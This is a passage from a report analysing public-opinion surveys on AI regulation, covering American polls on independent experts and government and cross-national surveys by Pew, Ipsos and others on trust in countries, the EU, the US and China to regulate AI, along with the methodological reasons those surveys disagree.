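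The largest majority comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, in which 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards and 9% opposed it. The result is more impressive because the question included the phrase "even if it slows down AI development". But the question offered no alternative approach, and the appeal of the word "independent" may have increased support.

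None of these questions specifies who would appoint or pay the experts, or what would happen if a company ignored them. A panel chosen by the White House, auditors hired by AI companies and a committee of academics could all claim to be independent. If the experts found a model dangerous, somebody with legal power, normally a government, would still have to stop its release. People who choose experts are therefore not necessarily rejecting government. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports that 64% supported, and 13% opposed, a 2023 proposal that combined government and expert roles through mandatory licences, safety evaluations and audits by independent experts.

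Support might also fall if specific experts were named. In 2018 no named company scored as well as the general category "tech companies", and real experts would have employers, funders and political reputations. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

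### Why people choose a regulator they distrust

Someone who distrusts the federal government can still have good reason to choose it over AI companies. She might, for example, think the government has a 35% chance of writing adequate safety rules and the companies a 15% chance.

Many real respondents must be in her position. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats in the February survey lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Four months later, 67% of Democrats in the institute's poll chose government-led standards. If both figures held for the same group, at least 41% (74 + 67 − 100) would hold both views. The two polls define Democrats differently, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

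A single survey gives firmer evidence of mixed feelings. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, found 72% at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI and 72% at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of it, so at least 44% had both concerns. Two Ipsos polls from the same week in July 2023 show a similar combination. *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports that most Americans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, yet in the other poll 71% wanted Congress to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

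Distrust can even increase the demand for regulation. Zhang and Dafoe cite *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), in which Aghion, Algan and colleagues found that people in less trusting societies wanted more government regulation, even when they thought their government was corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) later found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies. Americans don't seem to meet that condition in Pew's survey, where slightly more of them doubt the government than doubt companies. But Pew asked whether companies would behave responsibly, not whether they should regulate themselves. In Gallup's survey, only 16% would let each company write its own rules, which suggests that people trust companies much less with that job.

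Sceptics of regulation can reasonably object that the institute's government option describes a government that sets clear standards and checks whether companies meet them. People with low confidence in government doubt this would happen, so some of the 62% may have had a competent regulator in mind rather than the one they expect to get.

People who have little confidence in the government may still want it to regulate AI, since their complaint may be that it has not acted. In Annenberg's survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said it had done too much.

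## Whom people trust in other countries

People in most countries trust their own country to regulate AI more than Americans trust theirs. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to do this, compared with 44% in the United States. It is harder to say where trust is highest, because an Ipsos survey from the same spring ranks the countries quite differently.

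### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, plus surveys of Pew's American panel. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and face to face in 10 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In Australia, it used a probability panel that works mainly online. The American figures on trust come from Pew's March 2025 survey. Pew did not poll people in China, so its results for China show only how people in other countries see China.

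Respondents separately rated how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and their own country to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure.

| Median across 25 countries | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or no trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
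| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The median across countries can differ greatly from the share of all people who hold a view. Suppose 90% of people trust their government in a country of 100 million, 50% do in a country of 10 million, and 20% do in another of 10 million. The median is 50%, but 97 million of the 120 million people, or 81%, trust their government. Pew's median gives India and Greece equal weight. If Pew had weighted countries by population, trust in one's own country would be well above 55%, because India has by far the most people and the highest trust.

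### Who trusts whom

The medians hide very large differences. This table gives the percentage with a lot of or some trust in a selection of the countries.

| People in | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
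| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

Pew interviewed an average of about 1,200 people per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3 points before accounting for weighting. Most of these differences are much larger than that.

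Greeks and Nigerians trust each of the three foreign powers to govern AI more than they trust their own country. Nigerians trust the United States and China equally, and Kenyans trust the United States almost as much as China, which suggests that both publics are open to foreign regulators generally and have no special preference for China. Indonesians and South Africans trust China more than the United States and also view it more favorably overall.

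The EU's AI Act applies in both Germany and Greece, so different rules can't explain why Germans are 33 points more likely than Greeks to trust the EU to govern AI. Opinions of the EU itself are a likelier explanation.

The answers from India are even less likely to reflect views on AI policy. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, 35% had heard nothing, and 19% did not answer. Yet 71% had "a lot" of trust in India to regulate it. Only 6% were unsure or declined to answer when asked about India, compared with 31% when asked about the EU. Many respondents were probably expressing general confidence in their country. Similarly, about half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, so the 61% who trusted China to regulate it must include many people who knew little about the technology.

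### What goes with trust

In most of the countries, including the United States, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did. Pew counted people who named no party as non-supporters, so the comparison is partly between people who are engaged in politics and those who aren't.

People are much more likely to trust a foreign power to regulate AI if they view it favorably. Among Turks with a favorable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Trust also varies with ideology. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of people on the left. The left tends to trust the EU more than the right does. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it, compared with 61% of people on the right. Supporters of right-wing populist parties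 in Europe generally trusted the United States more, and the EU less, than other people did. Among Germans with a favorable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view. Donald Trump had just returned to office, so some answers about the United States may reflect opinions of him.

In 19 countries, younger adults were more likely than older adults to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over. Trust was also higher among people who were excited about AI. In Greece, 51% of those who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their own country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were more concerned than excited.

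None of these figures shows what causes trust. Greeks who are excited about AI may trust the regulator because they like AI, or they may be excited because they expect somebody to keep AI under control. Ipsos (2025) suggests the second explanation for the United States, where it thinks low trust in government could account for some of the nervousness about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG, uses a statistical model that also assumes confidence in safeguards affects how people feel about AI. In the model, belief in current safeguards, combined with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI, was the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems. But the researchers assumed this direction of cause and effect, and interviewing people only once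 cannot show whether they were right.

The groups also overlap. Young adults are more excited about AI and spend more time online, and Poushter and colleagues compare people on one characteristic at a time, so it is unclear how much of the age gap is due to age itself. Some of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust, because older people in several countries were more likely to say they were unsure about China. The best evidence about what causes differences in trust still comes from the United States, where Republicans and Democrats swapped places on trust in the government after the presidency changed hands.

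### Why Ipsos ranks countries differently

Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults under 75 in 30 countries in March and April 2025 and asked whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of [their country] to regulate AI responsibly". On average across countries, 54% agreed. Agreement was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%).

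Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes an annual review of AI, also reports that the United States came last. Its figures match those of Ipsos exactly, so it is evidently citing the same survey. The ranking is uncertain because Ipsos considers its American figure precise to within about 3.5 points either way, and Japan and Hungary are within 2 points of it. In Pew's survey, five countries were less trusting than the United States.

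People trusted companies slightly less than governments. An average of 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, ranging from 72% in Indonesia to 29% in Sweden. The United States was again near the bottom at 33%, about the same as its figure for the government. Hungarians trusted companies (55%) much more than they trusted their government. Protecting data is a narrower job than regulating AI, so these gaps don't show whom people would choose to govern AI.

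Pew and Ipsos both polled in 21 countries. The table shows the percentage who trusted their own country (Pew) or their own government (Ipsos) in 12 of them.

| Country | Pew | Ipsos | Ipsos minus Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 33% | 61% | +28 |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% | +17 |
| Italy | 37% | 50% | +13 |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% | +2 |
| Spain | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Japan | 41% | 32% | −9 |
| United States | 44% | 31% | −13 |
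| United Kingdom | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Germany | 70% | 49% | −21 |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% | −23 |
| Canada | 64% | 40% | −24 |
| India | 89% | 65% | −24 |

Across all 21 countries, the correlation between the two sets of figures is about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is low for two polls on nearly the same subject. Timing doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since Pew's American interviews took place within the two weeks of the Ipsos survey.

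The wording probably explains part of the gap. Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about the country, a wording that seems to get better ratings in American polls. If the same is true elsewhere, the Ipsos figures should be lower, as they are in 14 of the 21 countries. Ipsos also used the word "responsibly" where Pew used "effectively", which may have lowered its figures among people who consider their government competent but don't trust it to behave well. Neither difference explains why Argentines and Mexicans were so much more trusting in the Ipsos survey.

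The answer scales also differ. Pew offered "not sure", and 23% of Argentines chose it. Among Argentines with an opinion, trust was 43% in Pew's survey and 68% in Ipsos', so most of the gap remains. Ipsos also asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, a format that tends to raise agreement. If that tendency is stronger in Latin America than in northern Europe, it would help explain the pattern, but neither survey tested this.

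Differences in sampling may also explain some of the gaps between the surveys. Ipsos interviews almost entirely online, and it warns that its respondents in 12 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Its Indian sample is entirely urban, though most of those respondents were interviewed in person. Better-connected people may be keener on AI and therefore trust whoever regulates it more. That could explain why trust was higher in the Ipsos survey in Brazil and Mexico, but it was lower in South Africa and Turkey. The warning also doesn't apply to Argentina, which had the largest gap, because Ipsos considers its sample there representative of adults under 75.

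Reluctance to criticise the state in front of an interviewer may also affect answers in particular countries, but it can't be the general explanation for the difference between Pew's and Ipsos' figures. If it were, Pew's figures should exceed Ipsos' most where Pew interviewed face to face. In the seven such countries that both surveys covered, Pew's figures were 2 points lower on average, while in the 12 where Pew used the telephone they were about 10 points higher. Pew's American respondents, most of whom answered online without an interviewer, were still 13 points more trusting than those in the Ipsos survey.

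I would rely on a country's position only where the two surveys roughly agree. Indonesia and India are among the more trusting countries in both, and Japan and the United States are among the less trusting. The positions of Germany, Canada, Hungary and Argentina are very uncertain.

Ipsos and Pew also disagree about whether people in English-speaking countries trust their regulators less than people in Western Europe do. In the Ipsos survey, Britain, Canada and the United States rank below France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In Pew's survey, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom are all more trusting than France, Italy and Spain. A YouGov survey of nine countries, which looked at attitudes to AI itself, found people in English-speaking countries more negative than people in Western Europe.

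### Support for international rules

A different question is who should govern AI, whatever people think of the candidates' records. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and asked whether each of five kinds of regulator should regulate AI. The percentages who agreed were:

- international law and regulation: 76%
- industry, government and existing regulators together: 71%
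- the government, existing regulators or both: 69%
- the industry that uses or develops AI: 65%
- a dedicated, independent AI regulator: 64%

International law had majority support in every country, ranging from 60% to 86%. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, many AI systems operate across borders and come from companies based abroad. But respondents judged each option separately, and many evidently agreed with several. The most and least popular options were only 12 points apart. International law is also easy to support when respondents aren't told who would enforce it or what a country would have to give up.

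The independent regulator came last, but this may not conflict with the American preference for independent experts. A new agency differs from a group of outside experts, and 21% of respondents were neutral about it, which suggests that some had no clear idea of what it would be. Fewer people opposed it (15%) than opposed regulation by industry (18%).

In the same study, between 78% and 88% of people, depending on the type of economy, had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest. For national governments, the range was 58% to 65%. These figures include people who chose "moderate confidence", the middle of five answers, which raises the percentage for every institution. As in the 2018 American survey, the question about universities was not about regulating AI.

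Demand for more national regulation is also high. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports a survey by Ipsos and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, of 13,515 internet users in 16 economies. 82% of respondents agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI. Regional figures ranged from 80% in North America and Latin America to 86% in Africa, where the survey covered Kenya and South Africa. Trust in AI varied far more, from 31% in North America to 76% in Africa, so people who trust AI seem to want more regulation about as often as people who don't. However, respondents saw a single statement in favour of regulation, and a general tendency to agree with statements would also produce similar figures everywhere.

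Results in India depend heavily on the question asked. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 48% of Indians thought AI regulation was needed, the lowest share among the 47 countries surveyed, and that most thought there was already too much of it. But 73% of Indians considered the current rules and safeguards adequate, compared with 43% of people across all the countries and 29% of Americans. High trust in the state is consistent with low demand for new rules if people believe the existing ones are enough.

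Online samples are a particular problem in poorer countries. Half of all respondents in the Melbourne study had a university education. In Nigeria, 70% of its respondents called existing safeguards adequate, while only 46% of the Nigerians Pew interviewed face to face trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. The two surveys used different questions, but they also sampled different people. A third of Pew's Nigerian respondents had never heard of AI, and few such people would answer an online survey about it.

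### Interpreting high trust in China and the Gulf

Unlike Pew, Gillespie and colleagues included China, along with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In each country, at least 65% of respondents had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In China, 69% said the country's safeguards were adequate.

Some respondents in these countries may have hidden their doubts, since people can worry that somebody could trace their answers even in an online survey with no interviewer. A simpler explanation for China is that its respondents were more aware of AI rules. Of these respondents, 49% knew of a law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, the highest share in the study, compared with 17% overall. People who know that rules exist have more reason to think somebody is regulating AI, whether or not the rules work well. Confidence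 in government was also high in Norway and Singapore, so high figures are not in themselves a sign of fear.

Pollsters can test for hidden doubts with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and ask how many are true of the respondent, not which ones. The other half gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.5 implies that about 50% trust the government to regulate AI, though nobody has revealed their own answer. If 80% said they did when asked directly, the 30-point gap would estimate how many were hiding their doubts.
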